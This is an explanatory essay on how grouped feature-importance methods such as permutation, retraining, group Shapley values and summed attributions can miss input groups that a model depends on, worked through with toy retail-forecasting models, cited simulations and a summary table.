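# Can grouped feature-importance methods miss input groups that drive a model, and how should audits detect this?

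## What it means for an input group to drive a model, and how that is measured

A feature-importance method scores how much each input matters to a machine-learning model. For example, a model might use past sales, promotions and the weather to forecast how many units of a product a shop will sell tomorrow. Each of these kinds of data has several columns. The promotion data might include a flag for each of the next seven days, the size of the discount and the product's place in the leaflet. People who run shops want to know whether the model uses promotions, and rarely need a separate score for each day's flag. Analysts therefore often give all the columns of one kind a single score, treating them as an *input group*.

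Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022), in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*, give the usual reasons for grouping columns. The columns may come from one device or describe one kind of behaviour, or there may be hundreds, too many to interpret one at a time. They also warn that group scores and single-column scores measure different things and are usually not comparable.

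If promotions score near zero, the retailer may cancel the data feed that supplies them, and the planner may stop trusting the forecasts in campaign weeks. These two decisions depend on different facts, so the same score can be right for the first and badly wrong for the second.

### Three questions about one group

The planner wants to know whether the trained model's forecasts would change if someone replaced the promotion data with something uninformative. The size of that change is the model's *reliance* on the group, and measuring it takes only the two sets of forecasts, without sales figures. Someone who cares about accuracy wants to know how much the trained model's error would rise after the same replacement, which is the group's *predictive contribution*. Whoever pays for the data feed wants to know how much performance would be lost if the team trained a new model without promotion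 data from the start. That loss is the group's *necessity*.

These can differ completely. Suppose promotions run on a random half of all days, and each one added 20 units to sales in the year of the training data. Shoppers have since grown tired of them, and the effect has dropped to 10. In this toy case, past sales and weather predict ordinary sales exactly but don't indicate which days have promotions. The trained model adds 20 units on promotion days, so its predictions are 10 too high on those days and exact on the others, which gives a mean squared error of 50.

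Setting the flag to "no promotion" everywhere lowers the forecasts for promotion days by 20 units, so reliance is large. But those forecasts go from 10 units too high to 10 units too low, so the mean squared error stays at 50 and the predictive contribution is zero. A new model trained without the flag would learn to add 10 units every day, the average over the training year. Its forecasts would be exact on promotion days and 10 units too high on other days, so its mean squared error would also be 50 and the flag's necessity is zero.

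In this example, a method that scores promotions at zero has clearly missed them for the planner's purposes, but not for the data buyer's. "Missed" has no meaning until the auditor chooses which of the three quantities to measure. A *missed group* is one that scores near zero even though the model depends on it in the sense the auditor has chosen.

### Replacing a group in the frozen model

*Frozen-model removal* leaves the trained model as it is and overwrites the group's values. Write $X_G$ for the columns in group $G$, $X_{-G}$ for all the others, $\tilde X_G$ for the replacement values, $Y$ for the true sales, $\hat f$ for the trained model and $L$ for the loss, the measure of error. Then

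$$\text{reliance}_G = E\big[(\hat f(X_G, X_{-G}) - \hat f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}))^2\big]$$

$$\text{contribution}_G = E\big[L(\hat f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}), Y)\big] - E\big[L(\hat f(X_G, X_{-G}), Y)\big]$$

The most common way to get replacement values is to shuffle the existing ones. Au and colleagues define *grouped permutation* as shuffling the rows of the whole group together. The promotion calendar for a day in March may then sit beside the sales history and weather for a day in October, but its flag and discount stay paired. This takes little compute because no model has to be trained. Each shuffle requires one run of the model over the test data, and several shuffles are needed to average out chance.

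The name "permutation importance" covers both formulas, which causes some confusion. *LUCID* (2026) defines it as a discrepancy between two predictions, which is reliance. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, the paper behind a software package for the statistical language R, define it as a rise in loss. For squared error the two differ by one term:

$$\text{contribution}_G = \text{reliance}_G + 2\,E\big[(Y - \hat f(X))(\hat f(X) - \hat f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}))\big]$$

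The extra term links the model's existing errors to the change in its forecasts. It is zero for a perfect forecaster, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) states the equality for that case. In the toy shop, the term is −200 and cancels a reliance of 200. An auditor can therefore infer reliance from a rise in error when the model is very accurate, but should be wary of doing so otherwise.

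Most models cannot run with a hole in the input, so something has to fill the gap. The values that stand in for a removed group are the *removal baseline*. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brings 26 published methods under one scheme in which they differ by how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarise the influence of each input. The baseline belongs to the "how they remove" part, and it is easy to overlook. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the prediction from a kept set $S$ of inputs as an average over stand-ins for the rest, $\bar S$:

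$$\hat f(x_S) = E_{q(x_{\bar S})}\big[\hat f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big]$$

The distribution $q$ can put all its weight on one fixed value, such as zero or the mean. It can be the marginal distribution, which means drawing values at random from other cases, as a shuffle does. Or it can be the conditional distribution, which gives only values that are plausible given the inputs still in place. For a wet Tuesday in December after a week of rising sales, it would give only promotion calendars that are plausible under those conditions.

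In the toy shop, the predictive contribution of promotions depends on the baseline, even with the same model and data. Setting the flag to "no promotion" leaves the mean squared error at 50, so the contribution is 0. Shuffling the flag raises the error to 150, because the model then predicts 20 extra units on some ordinary days, so the contribution is 100.

More important for audits, Lin and colleagues prove that two models can agree on every realistic input and still get different scores under fixed or shuffled values. Those values produce inputs that never occur, and the models may behave differently on them. The models get equal scores when the values are drawn from the conditional distribution instead. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers altered models to hide their reliance on sensitive inputs from two popular scoring methods, and a later finding that conditional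 removal exposes this reliance.

Conditional removal requires estimating the conditional distribution, which is harder and more error-prone than shuffling. It also narrows the score's meaning to what the group adds beyond the other inputs. If last week's sales already reveal when promotions run, conditional replacement produces nearly the same promotion calendar, and the score falls however strongly the forecasts respond to the promotion flag.

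*Deletion and insertion curves* use repeated frozen-model removal to check another method's ranking of the inputs. For a deletion curve, the analyst removes inputs in order, highest score first, and plots the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, a class probability falls early, or a forecast moves early towards its value when every input is at the baseline. An insertion curve starts from that all-baseline input and restores the inputs in the same order, so a good ranking brings the output back early. Each curve is usually summarized by the area under it. Each step takes one run of the model, and there may be hundreds of steps for pixels but only three for the shop's three groups. If the ranking missed an important group, the shop's deletion curve would hardly move until that group was removed. A different baseline can change the shape of the curve.

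### Training a new model without the group

*Group hold-out retraining* drops the group's columns from the data, trains a new model $\hat f_{-G}$ on what remains and compares:

$$\text{necessity}_G = E\big[L(\hat f_{-G}(X_{-G}), Y)\big] - E\big[L(\hat f(X), Y)\big]$$

Refitting requires one additional full training run per group. If training involves randomness, Burk and colleagues recommend several refits. Au and colleagues describe the underlying question as whether the group can be removed from the data without hurting performance, and they state explicitly that permutation does not answer it.

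Burk and colleagues distinguish the fitted model, the learner (the training procedure, which would give a somewhat different model on another sample) and the process that generated the data. Reliance and predictive contribution are facts about the fitted model. Necessity is a fact about the learner, so a measure of it does not describe the particular forecaster in the shop. Necessity becomes a fact about the data only in the limit. For single inputs under squared error, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the condition that the models fitted with and without the input both converge to the best possible predictors.

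An example from gamma-ray astronomy shows how far practice can fall short of that limit. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026) trained classifiers to tell gamma rays from background particles in simulated telescope images, then retrained them without one measured property at a time. With several telescopes, removing the width of the light spot lowered the quality factor of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) by 1.44 points from 5.79. The same removal lowered the quality factor of LightGBM, which builds its trees in sequence, by only 0.13 points from 6.73. LightGBM's largest drop, 1.02 points, came from removing an angular distance. These results are preliminary and cover only single inputs, but they suggest that any claim that an input is necessary should name the learner.

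### Dividing up the total

Taking one group away while all the others stay is a rather particular test. A *group Shapley value* instead averages a group's marginal effect over all combinations of the other groups. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, put whole groups in the place of players. A value function $v(T)$ gives what the groups in a set $T$ achieve together, and with $g$ groups in all the score of $G$ is

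$$\phi_G = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus G} \frac{|T|!\,(g - |T| - 1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(T \cup G) - v(T)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $|T|$ counts groups, whatever their number of columns. For promotions ($P$) beside past sales ($S$) and weather ($W$) this is short enough to write out:

$$\phi_P = \tfrac13[v(P) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac16[v(SP) - v(S)] + \tfrac16[v(WP) - v(W)] + \tfrac13[v(SWP) - v(SW)]$$

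The weights come from averaging over the orders in which the three groups can be added one at a time. Of the six possible orders, promotions come first in two, last in two, second after sales in one, and second after weather in one. Within any order, the gains add up to $v(SWP) - v(\emptyset)$, so the groups' scores, which are their average gains, add up to the same total. This property is much of the method's appeal.

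The scores' total depends on the value function. Jullum and colleagues explain single predictions. Their $v(T)$ is the expected forecast given only the groups in $T$, and the scores sum to the difference between this day's forecast and the average forecast. Au and colleagues explain performance and give two versions. In the first, $v(T)$ is how much the frozen model's error falls when the groups in $T$ get their true values back and everything else stays shuffled. In the second, the analyst trains a new model on the groups in $T$ alone, and $v(T)$ is its improvement over always predicting the mean.

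Both versions are called Shapley, but they measure different things. The frozen version divides up the accuracy of the forecaster the shop is running, while the retrained version divides up the accuracy a training procedure can get from the data. Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026), in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, make the same distinction for a neural network in climate modelling. They use retraining to learn how informative a set of inputs is for a class of models, and SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, to divide their existing network's predictions among its inputs. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, SHAP's inventors replaced retraining with averaging over a fixed model to save computation.

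The computation grows quickly with the number of groups, because the formula has $2^{g-1}$ terms per group. Jullum and colleagues point out that going from 50 single inputs to 5 groups cuts the work by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. The retrained version needs seven trained models for three groups and 1,023 for ten, so in practice people sample combinations or use the frozen version. Even then, the computation can still be heavy. Ismaili and colleagues had nearly ten million training samples, so they computed SHAP on batches of 1,000 and repeated this on ten random subsets.

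An analyst who already has scores for the single columns may simply add them up within each group:

$$\phi^{\text{sum}}_G = \sum_{j \in G} \phi_j$$

*Summed attribution* adds up the scores of a group's columns. The addition takes almost no computation, but the column scores may take a great deal, since exact Shapley values for single columns require the exponential sum that grouping was meant to avoid. Jullum and colleagues prove that summed and group Shapley values coincide if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent of each other, conditions they call rare in practice. In their simulations with linear models, the two scores diverged as correlation grew. With a non-linear model in which inputs from different groups interacted, they differed widely even at zero correlation. Column scores for one forecast can be positive or negative,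 so the result also depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after adding.

### Frozen or retrained

The case for retraining starts from the fact that shuffling correlated inputs can create unrealistic combinations. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with both gender and pregnancy among its inputs. If pregnancy is shuffled, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. In the shop example, shuffling the weather can pair a heatwave with January sales. The model has no training data near such points, so its output there depends more on how the learning method extrapolates than on anything the model learnt about sales.

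To see how much this distorts the scores, they generated data from a known linear formula with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated, and trained models on 2,000 rows, 50 times. Three other inputs had the same true weight as the correlated pair. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the pair above those three and frequently above an input with a larger weight. For linear regression the ranking stayed correct, so the distortion occurs only when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. Retraining avoids it by design, as Pagliaro and La Barbera stress, because the new model receives only real combinations of its inputs.

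I would not conclude from this that shuffling is useless to an audit for missed groups.

The distortion in that experiment makes scores too high, while the concern in this kind of audit is scores that are too low. Borgonovo and colleagues also object to unrestricted shuffling, but they cite a proof that the squared change in predictions under free shuffling is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the input. Free shuffling is therefore a sound way to detect whether the model depends on an input at all, but the size of the score should be treated with suspicion.

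The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the one in use. A forecaster trained without promotions may learn to infer them from last week's sales and do nearly as well, because the two input groups contain overlapping information. Its accuracy doesn't show how the shop's current forecaster will perform if the promotion feed fails. The same objection applies to benchmarks that grade attribution methods by removing the top-scored inputs and retraining.

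Retraining also gives noisy estimates. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a test with an artificial input that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real inputs and carried no information of its own, so its necessity is zero in theory. The retrained estimates varied a good deal and were often not zero. Permutation gave zero because the fitted model had filtered the input out during training.

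Conditional replacement falls between the two approaches. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes it as reusing the same model while breaking an input's link with the outcome and preserving its link with the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by predicting an input from the others, on a transformed scale, and shuffling only the residuals. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed within the region occupied by the real data. The method keeps the deployed model and avoids unrealistic combinations such as pregnant men, but it credits a group only with information the other groups lack, so it cannot replace a measure of reliance.

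The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, as a small real dataset from Au and colleagues shows. They trained a random forest to predict the heat value of fossil fuels from humidity and two spectra, one ultraviolet-visible and one near-infrared. Shuffling the ultraviolet-visible group raised the mean squared error by 2.85, but training without it lowered the error by 2.14. Some of this disagreement may be chance, since there were only 129 samples. If the results hold, an auditor should report that the trained forest's accuracy depends on the ultraviolet-visible spectrum, while a laboratory planning its next model has a reason to stop measuring that spectrum.

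## Small worked models in which each method misses a group

In a toy model, we know exactly how the output depends on the inputs. With two inputs and one line of arithmetic, anyone can work out every score by hand and easily see why a score is zero. We can't do this with the fossil-fuel data. When two tests disagree about the ultraviolet-visible spectrum, there is no correct answer to check them against, because nobody knows exactly how the heat value depends on the spectrum.

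The four models below each have two groups, with one column per group. The removal baseline is always zero, and errors are mean squared errors.

### Two copies of one signal

Suppose a shop's leaflet lists exactly the products on promotion, so the leaflet schedule $B$ duplicates the promotion calendar $A$. For simplicity, let both equal the target $Y$, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The trained model, $\hat f(A, B) = A$, makes no errors and does not use $B$.

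Setting $A$ to its mean of zero in the frozen model turns every forecast into 0, and the error rises from 0 to $E[Y^2] = 1$. Setting $B$ to zero changes nothing. Frozen-model removal therefore gives $A$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 0. (Shuffling would give $A$ a score of 2, because the variance of the stray value adds to the variance of the target, and $B$ would still get 0.)

Group hold-out retraining gives a different result. A model retrained without $A$ learns to use $B$ and makes no errors, and a model retrained without $B$ uses $A$ as before, so both groups have a necessity of 0. A model trained without either can only predict the mean, and its error is 1.

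Each of those zeros is correct for one data feed considered alone, but a retailer that cancels both feeds because each scored zero loses all of the forecaster's accuracy.

For the group Shapley value with retraining, $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1$, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(AB) - v(B)] = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0) = \tfrac12$$

and $\phi_B$ is the same. In the frozen version $v(B)$ is 0, because this particular model gets nothing from $B$, and the scores are 1 and 0.

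A learner could fit the data equally well with $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B$ instead of $A$ alone. Removing either group from that frozen model raises the error by only $\tfrac14$. With $k$ equally weighted copies, removing one raises the error by $1/k^2$, so ten copies score 0.01 each, although removing all ten raises the error by 1. Redundancy can therefore cause frozen-model removal, as well as retraining, to miss a signal.

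How a learning algorithm treats copies of an input is partly a design decision. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) used explainable boosting machines, which learn one curve per input and add the curves up. These machines split a shared signal evenly between highly correlated inputs, while at least one other additive method is designed to put all of it on a single input. In a test with a million synthetic rows and an exact copy of the one useful input, each input's curve captured half of the signal. Scored as one group, the two inputs had about twice the importance of either alone.

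### Either input is enough

Now suppose the forecaster adds an uplift of 1 if a product is on promotion, in the leaflet, or both. For inputs that are 0 or 1, this is $\hat f(a, b) = a + b - ab$. Consider a product with $a = b = 1$.

The output is 1. Removing the promotion gives $\hat f(0, 1) = 1$, and removing the leaflet gives $\hat f(1, 0) = 1$, so both groups score 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. This is usually called saturation, where one group alone raises the output to its maximum and adding the other has no effect. With the copies, the overlap was in the data, but here it is in the model's formula, and the two inputs may be entirely unrelated.

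A deletion curve for this product stays flat after the first removal and drops by 1 after the second, whichever order the analyst chooses. An insertion curve jumps at the first restoration and then stays flat. An analyst who reads either curve one step at a time will attribute the whole change to one group because of its position in the order.

Methods based on slopes have the same problem. The slope of the output with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 here. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input. The slope falls from 1 to 0 along this path, so each group scores $\tfrac12$. Each group's Shapley value is also $\tfrac12$, since the output is 1 with either group alone or with both.

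Saturation is mainly a danger when explaining single predictions. If promotions and leaflets are independent coin flips, a quarter of all products are on promotion but not in the leaflet, and removing the promotion from those products lowers the output from 1 to 0. The squared change averaged over all products is therefore $\tfrac14$, so the average detects the group. Retraining also detects it. Without the promotion flag, the best new model predicts 1 for products in the leaflet and $\tfrac12$ for the rest, with a mean squared error of $\tfrac18$. But if the shop nearly always uses promotions and leaflets together, products with only one of them are rare, and both averages shrink towards zero.

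### A product of two groups

In the third model, the target is $Y = AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The trained model computes the product exactly.

A natural way to score a group is by how well it predicts the target on its own, and here both $A$ and $B$ score 0. When $A = 1$, the target is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so the best forecast from $A$ alone is 0, with an error of 1. Always predicting the mean gives the same error. The same is true of $B$. Keeping one group in the frozen model and setting the other to zero also gives a forecast of 0 and a score of 0.

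Removing either $A$ or $B$ from the full set gives the opposite answer. The error rises from 0 to 1, whether the analyst freezes the model or retrains it. Each group has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$.

This matters for procedures that start with no groups and add them one at a time. Au and colleagues propose a sequential search that trains on each group alone, keeps the best one if its improvement exceeds a threshold, and then looks for a second group to add. On the product model, this search would stop at the first step and return an empty set. Making the groups somewhat unbalanced barely helps. If $B$ is $+1$ in 60 per cent of cases, the best forecast from $A$ alone becomes $0.2A$, and the score of $A$ rises from 0 to 0.04.

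### A sign that flips

Let $a$ indicate that an advertising campaign is running and $b$ that the campaign belongs to a competitor. The shop's own campaign raises sales by 1, a competitor's campaign lowers them by 1, and without a campaign sales do not change, so $\hat f(a, b) = a(1 - 2b)$. On a day with a competitor's campaign, $a = b = 1$ and the output is $-1$.

With the baseline at zero, $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(a) = 1$, $v(b) = 0$ and $v(ab) = -1$, which gives

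$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(-1 - 0) = 0, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(-1 - 1) = -1$$

The scores add up to the output, and the campaign's exact Shapley value is zero, even though the campaign changes the output by 1 in every combination. It raises the output when $b$ is absent and lowers it when $b$ is present, so the two effects average to zero. Integrated gradients also gives 0 for the campaign and $-1$ for $b$. Frozen-model removal detects the group, because removing $a$ changes the output from $-1$ to 0.

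The cancellation can occur with a campaign of any size. For any values of $a$ and $b$, the formula gives $\phi_a = a(1 - b)$, so with $b = 1$ a campaign five times as large changes the output by 5 and still scores 0. An analyst who averages absolute scores over many days will detect the group if the test data include days with the shop's own campaigns, but not if they contain only competitors' campaigns. Averaging the absolute size of each marginal effect would give $a$ a score of 1, but the scores would no longer add up to the output.

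Retraining on data where $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips also finds both. Without $a$, a new model predicts $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ depending on $b$ and has an error of $\tfrac14$. Without $b$, it can only predict 0 and has an error of $\tfrac12$.

The standard axioms behind Shapley values do not rule out a zero like this one, because none of them guarantees that a group with a score of zero changes nothing. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) states the relevant axiom for groups, which covers only the converse: if a group changes nothing when added to any combination of the others, its score is zero. The sign-flip model satisfies this axiom.

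The table lists all the scores. For the copies and the product, the scores are changes in mean squared error, and "group alone" means a model trained only on that group. For the other two models, the scores are changes in the output for the single case where both inputs are 1, except in the retraining column, which gives the rise in error on the coin-flip data. All scores except the Shapley values omit the sign of the change.

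| Model | Group | Frozen-model removal | Retraining without the group | Group alone | Group Shapley value | Both removed from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ retrained, 1 frozen | 1 |
| Copies | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ retrained, 0 frozen | 1 |
| Either is enough | a | 0 | ⅛ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Either is enough | b | 0 | ⅛ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Product | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
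| Product | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Sign flip | a | 1 | ¼ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign flip | b | 2 | ½ | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every method that scores one group at a time has at least one zero in its column for a group that matters. Removing both groups together gives 1 in all four models, so it is a useful companion test, but it can also miss groups that matter. With $\hat f(a, b) = a - b$ and both inputs at 1, the output is 0 before and after removing the pair, although removing either input alone changes it by 1.

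### Near-copies, loose groups and large groups

In practice, groups are rarely exact copies, and trained models are rarely as simple as $\hat f = A$. The simulations by Au and colleagues are somewhat more realistic, and the true formula is still known.

Their test of correlated groups used 1,000 generated rows with three groups of ten columns. The columns of $G_1$ were noisy versions of one hidden signal, $G_2$ was a copy of $G_1$ with a little noise added, and $G_3$ came from a second, independent signal. The target was the second signal plus twice the first, with slight noise. The model was a support vector machine, a standard method for learning smooth non-linear functions.

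Retraining without $G_1$ lowered the error by 0.01, retraining without $G_2$ left it unchanged to two decimals, and retraining without $G_3$ raised it by 1.01. On this test, only the weaker signal, $G_3$, seems to matter. In the frozen model, shuffling gave scores of 2.64, 2.57 and 1.75 for $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$, and the group Shapley values were 4.12, 4.01 and 1.54. The model evidently used both copies, so frozen-model removal did not miss either of them.

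The results also give a rough estimate of the joint loss. Predicting the mean gives an error of about 5, the target's variance by construction. Training on $G_3$ alone, which is the same as holding out both copies, lowers that error by only 0.58. The full model's error was about 0.2, so holding out both copies raises the error by more than 4. That is about four times the increase from holding out $G_3$, the group that seemed indispensable, even though each copy has a necessity of zero.

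Au and colleagues ran their sequential search on the same data to see how few groups were enough. Over 100 random splits, it picked $G_1$ first 46 times and $G_2$ first 54 times. It always added $G_3$ next, which reduced the error from 1.2 to 0.2. Adding the remaining copy improved the error by more than a threshold of 0.001 in only 15 splits. An auditor who ran the search once would usually get a list that omitted one of the copies, and either copy would be about equally likely to be missing.

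A second simulation varied the correlation inside groups while keeping the groups independent of each other. Three groups affected the target through the same formula, and a fourth had no effect. When the correlation within every group was around 0.9, all the methods gave the three active groups similar scores. When Au and colleagues weakened the correlation in two of them, the scores of those two groups fell. In the permutation-based scores, the least correlated active group was on average less than half as important as the most correlated one. The drop was larger for a random forest than for a support vector machine, and smaller for methods that retrain the model than for those that permute its inputs.

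Au and colleagues suggest that the models had learned effects different from the true ones. They counted how often the forest's trees used each column for their first split. Every column in the tight group, including those with no influence on the target, was used more often than any column in the other groups. If so, the scores accurately reflect what the forest learned but not how the groups affect the target in the data. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the formula contains terms that reinforce or offset each other when their columns move together. The same formula may therefore not give a loose group and a tight group the same influence on the target.

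The third simulation examines group size. One group had six columns, two of them useful, and the other had two columns, one of them useful. All three useful columns had the same true weight. The group Shapley values were about 1.1 and 0.55, in proportion to the number of useful columns. Some earlier work divides a group's score by its number of columns so that large groups don't score higher just because of their size. Here, dividing gives 0.18 and 0.27, which reverses the order. The risk for an audit grows with the size of the group, since the first group would have a normalised score of only 0.0055 if its two useful columns were among 200.

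### Adding up column scores

When columns are redundant, summed attribution can miss a group that the group Shapley value detects. Suppose 100 columns are all copies of the target, so any one of them is enough for a perfect forecast. Each column's Shapley value with retraining is 0.01. If the promotion group is one of those columns and the sales-history group is the other 99, the summed scores are 0.01 and 0.99. The group Shapley values are $\tfrac12$ each, because each group enters as one unit and either group is enough for a perfect forecast.

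Chen and colleagues show that the sum can also change when the model does not. Their example is a credit score that saturates in the same way as the promotion-or-leaflet model, because any one of several large inputs pushes the output to nearly 1. One column counts payments less than three months late, another counts payments more than three months late, and a third holds income. For a borrower whose late payments are all more than three months late, the Shapley scores of the two late-payment columns sum to about $\tfrac12$. If the bank replaces the first column with the total number of late payments, each of the three columns is sufficient by itself, and the late-payment sum rises to about $\tfrac23$, even though the model's output is the same for every borrower. The group Shapley value is $\tfrac12$ with either set of columns.

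Chen and colleagues also require that if raising an input always raises the output, raising it should not lower its group's score. In another small credit model, two more late payments lowered the summed Shapley score from 1.33 to 1.16, while the group Shapley value stayed at 1.00. They conclude that group Shapley values are preferable wherever the inputs have a natural grouping. That seems right for choosing between the two methods, but these axioms don't cover cancellation between groups. The sign-flip model has only one column per group, so summing Shapley values gives the same zero.

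Cancellation can also happen inside a group. Bosschieter and colleagues score a group by adding up its columns' contributions for each case and then averaging the absolute value of the sum. They tested this on a label that is 1 when $x > z$, where $z$ is $x$ plus random noise. Raising $x$ makes a label of 1 more likely and raising $z$ makes it less likely. Because the two inputs move together, their contributions nearly cancel in most cases. The group of both inputs scored lower than either input alone, although the label depends on nothing else. Taking absolute values before adding would prevent the cancellation, but a group's score would then be the sum of its columns' scores and would grow with the number of columns, so Bosschieter and colleagues reject this option.

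Jullum and colleagues used simulations to study how often summed and group scores differ in less contrived settings. They drew ten normally distributed inputs with a common correlation between 0 and 0.9 and split them either into three groups of four, four and two or into five pairs. The models were linear or built from cosines, and each came in three versions: without interactions, with interactions inside groups, and with interactions between groups. They scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1, computed both kinds of score for 100 test cases, and averaged the absolute gap between them.

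The gap caused by correlation in the linear models was generally larger with three groups than with five, possibly because a sum over more columns varies more. To find out which correlations were responsible, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was weak, the gap was small, even though columns within each group were strongly correlated. With three groups, any increase in between-group correlation widened the gap, while with five groups of two, only strong correlation did. They present the gaps as box plots on a logarithmic scale, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

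In the linear models, products of inputs from different groups did not create a gap between a group's summed score and its group Shapley value. In the preprint of their paper, Au and colleagues split a group's Shapley value into main effects and interactions. When an interaction involves one column from each of two groups, both methods give half of it to each group, so it cancels in the comparison. Only interactions among three or more columns can leave a difference. For example, the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero gives each column $\tfrac13$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, its summed score is $\tfrac23$ and its group Shapley value is $\tfrac12$.

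By the same algebra, the two scores should be equal in Jullum and colleagues' cosine model when the inputs are independent, because every interaction involves just two columns. The wide gap they found at zero correlation is therefore puzzling. They estimated each expected forecast from 1,000 random draws, and they note that this alone keeps the measured gap from being exactly zero. Sampling error is a plausible cause of the wide gap, since the interaction terms are polynomials that occasionally take very large values, but their paper doesn't confirm this. The evidence that correlation between groups separates the two scores is stronger.

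### Conditional and marginal removal

The copies model has one more complication, which is that its frozen Shapley values depend on how the analyst fills in the missing group. For one case with $A = B = a$, the conditional and marginal value functions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T) = E\big[\hat f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(T) = E\big[\hat f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\big]$$

Here $\bar T$ is the set of groups outside $T$. If only $B$ is present, marginal removal replaces $A$ with random values that have mean 0, so $v_{\text{marg}}(B) = 0$. The scores are then $\phi_A = a$ and $\phi_B = 0$, so $A$, the group that appears in the formula, gets all the credit.

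In the conditional version, $B$ is a copy of $A$, so conditioning on $B$ fixes $A$ at $a$ and $v_{\text{cond}}(B) = a$. The two groups are then interchangeable, and each scores $a/2$. The model never uses $B$, but $B$ gets half the credit because it carries the same information as $A$.

Between these extremes the split is gradual. If $A$ and $B$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the expected value of $A$ given $B = b$ is $\rho b$, and

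$$\phi_A = a - \tfrac12 \rho b, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12 \rho b$$

At a correlation of 0.9, a group the model ignores gets a score of $0.45b$. Conditional removal of one group at a time instead gives a score of 0 to each group that has an exact copy.

Jullum and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one ignores dependence between inputs, which in their view can make explanations inconsistent. This preference seems mistaken for the planner's question. Overwriting the leaflet schedule $B$ does not change the forecasts, but a reader would expect it to from a conditional score of $a/2$. The conditional score is more suitable for checking whether a kind of information reaches the forecasts by any route, as when a postcode stands in for a sensitive attribute that the model does not have.

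The choice of baseline also matters for marginal scores. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that the marginal Shapley value is an average over many single baselines, each drawn from the data. They recommend this average instead of a single baseline, which can hide any input equal to it. Averaging partly fixes the miss in the sign-flip model. With baselines drawn from independent coin flips, the scores of $a$ and $b$ change from 0 and $-1$ to $-\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac34$. The campaign's score is no longer 0, but it is still small for a group that can move the output by 1 in either direction.

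### Should copies share the credit?

The main argument for Shapley values under redundancy is that two informative groups do not mask each other. Retraining gives both copies a score of 0, so an auditor screening for groups to examine further would drop both. The Shapley value with retraining gives them $\tfrac12$ each, so both stay on the list. But this depends on the value function. The frozen marginal version finds both copies only if the model uses both, as the support vector machine did. Each copy's share also shrinks as the number of copies grows, falling to 0.1 with ten copies. One remedy, which Jullum and colleagues suggest for columns, is to put strongly dependent inputs into the same group. The whole signal then gets one score, but a retailer cannot use that score to decide between the promotion feed and the leaflet feed.

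*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) argues that a positive Shapley value does not show that a player is irreplaceable. Its players are whole models instead of input groups, but the arithmetic is the same. If two identical models each achieve a score of 1 and the pair achieves no more, each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$, yet either could be removed without loss. The axioms force these values, because they must add up to 1 and players that contribute equally must have equal values.

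In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a niche specialist, the Shapley value was high for the clone and low for the specialist, even though the other two models could not reproduce the specialist's behaviour. You's alternative measures how much of a model's output remains after subtracting the best weighted mixture of the other models' outputs. It was close to zero for the clone and highest for the specialist. Shapley values could likewise be low for an input group that matters on few days but has no substitute, such as a product-recall notice.

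The worked models strengthen this objection. With retraining, both groups have a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$ in the copies model and in the product model, even though either copy can be dropped without loss and the product model is useless if either factor is missing. With only two groups, the Shapley value is the average of what a group achieves alone and what the full set loses without it. These are 1 and 0 for a copy, and 0 and 1 for a factor of the product, so averaging them removes the difference that the data buyer needs to know about.

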